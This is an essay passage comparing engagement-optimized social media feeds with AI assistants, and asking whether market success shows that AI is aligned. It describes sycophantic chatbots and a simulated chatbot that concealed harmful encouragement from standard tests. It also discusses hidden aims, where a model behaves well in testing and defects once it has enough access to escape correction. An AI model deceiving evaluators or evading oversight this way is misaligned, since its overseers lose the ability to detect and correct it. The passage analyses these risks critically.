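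People who trust assistants more can reply that users can question an assistant's single voice. They can ask it for the other side's best argument or put the same question to a rival's model, which is much easier than finding out what a feed left out. An assistant's memory of its users can help them as well as advertisers. The trials in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge and weakened conspiracy beliefs have so far shown no sign of the fragmentation that Gürsun predicts.

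However, Gürsun and Hitzig make the good point that the argument about work describes Anthropic's corporate customers much better than it describes people who use ChatGPT for free and ask it about their marriages. According to The Decoder, Hitzig also contends that OpenAI already optimizes for engagement and has made its chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. OpenAI's promise concerns time spent, so a company could keep such a promise and still reward other kinds of engagement. A single app can also combine a feed and an assistant. In September 2025, Meta added Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, to its assistant app, and O'Brien reported that Vibes recommends videos based on what people have already engaged with.

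Assistants may also be harder for outsiders to check. The audits of Twitter had a chronological feed as a baseline, but an assistant's advice about whether to leave a job has no equivalent. Researchers can compare assistants with one another or with human advisers, as Cheng and colleagues did, but if every assistant is too agreeable, comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

The argument that customers can judge an assistant's finished work also gets weaker as assistants do more of the work. Anthropic wants Claude to handle assignments that last for weeks and eventually to run as millions of copies at once. According to Franzen, the company's prospectus warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with such systems. A customer can judge a short program by reading every line, but may check only whether three weeks of work seems to run, which is closer to giving it a thumbs-up.

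Both sides are probably right about different products. A free chatbot that carries ads and discusses people's private lives shares a lot with a feed, and a companion app shares even more. A coding tool that a firm pays for by usage shares much less. But an assistant that takes actions on people's behalf can do damage that no feed could, whoever pays for it, and the history of feeds offers little evidence about that risk.

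### A mistaken objective or a hidden aim

Feeds went wrong because engineers gave the software an objective that was close to the right one but not the same, and the software pursued it. Many AI safety researchers worry about a different failure, in which a model learns an aim that its developers didn't intend. The model might behave well during training and testing because good behaviour serves that aim, then stop once circumstances change, for instance when it has enough access that nobody can easily correct it. Until then, its behaviour would look like that of a model with no such aim.

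The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Altman's remark about feeds gives the wrong impression, because it suggests that the difficulty lies in choosing long-term goals over short-term ones. Lifland is most concerned that nobody will be able to give a superintelligent system any chosen goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, replied that giving a system a long-term goal is one case of giving it any goal, so Altman's target was sound. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, quotes both and takes a position between them. He considers feeds a helpful illustration. In his view, they are plainly aligned to the companies, so Altman's kind of alignment has to mean serving users' long-term interests, though how long-term and how paternalistic it should be is left open. He adds that people already know how to build a feed that serves users far better, and why companies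 don't, while the general problem is "vastly harder".

Mowshowitz is too confident about feeds, given that the researchers who tested five alternatives for six months found no gain in well-being. But he and Lifland are right that the two failures call for different remedies. Someone who discovers that replies have too much weight in a feed can lower it, but there may be no such number to change if a model has learned an aim that nobody chose.

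They also differ in which faults come to light once a product is on the market. A near miss shows up in ordinary use. People complain about their feeds, employees run surveys, and researchers compare one ranking with another. Wide use can also expose rare faults. If a model misbehaves at random in one task in a million, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it. But if 1.2 billion people each give the model one task a week, it will misbehave about 1,200 times a week, and somebody will probably notice.

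This doesn't work if the misbehaviour depends on a situation that hasn't come up yet. Then 1.2 billion tasks produce no examples, and ten times as many wouldn't either. Customers have no basis for preferring the honest model, because both models have given them the same service, and a rival can't advertise a difference it can't demonstrate. A model's popularity is therefore not evidence of whether it would misbehave in that situation.

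Demand for AI models doesn't seem to depend on anyone having ruled out hidden aims. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists among its risks that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The same prospectus shows revenue about fourteen times as high as a year before. This is only limited evidence, because companies put every danger they can think of into a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and customers might reasonably judge that today's models are safe enough for the work at hand.

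The market tolerated a fault in feeds that insiders had documented for years, but this is weak evidence that it would do no better with a fault nobody can see, though that may be true. Companies kept engagement-based ranking after they knew about its problems, so the record covers what happens after detection. It contains no case of a hidden aim, either undetected or caught. The fault in feeds was also mild for most people. Developers who found that a widely used assistant had been deceiving them would have much stronger reasons to withdraw it than Facebook had to give up MSI, and OpenAI took only a few days to withdraw a model that was merely too flattering.

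One finding does link the two kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to save harmful encouragement for the few simulated users who would welcome it, and standard tests didn't detect this. The chatbot was pursuing the mistaken objective it had been given, not a secret plan, but concealment helped it achieve that objective. Tolerating near misses could therefore make AI systems harder to inspect, even if it never gives one a hidden aim.

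This limit narrows the precedent, but the precedent still counts against the claim that a product must roughly do what its users want if millions of them choose it and could leave. One kind of counterexample is enough to refute that claim as a general rule, and a popular product with a near-miss goal is a counterexample whether or not hidden aims ever occur. Feeds can't support a prediction that AI systems will have hidden aims.

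The history of feeds also can't support a prediction that society will notice and correct an AI model that pursues the wrong goal. Society noticed what was wrong with feeds, and slowly began to correct it, because users complained and because employees measured the problem and wrote memos, which lawyers later obtained. If employees saw nothing wrong with an AI model, they would have no problem to document.
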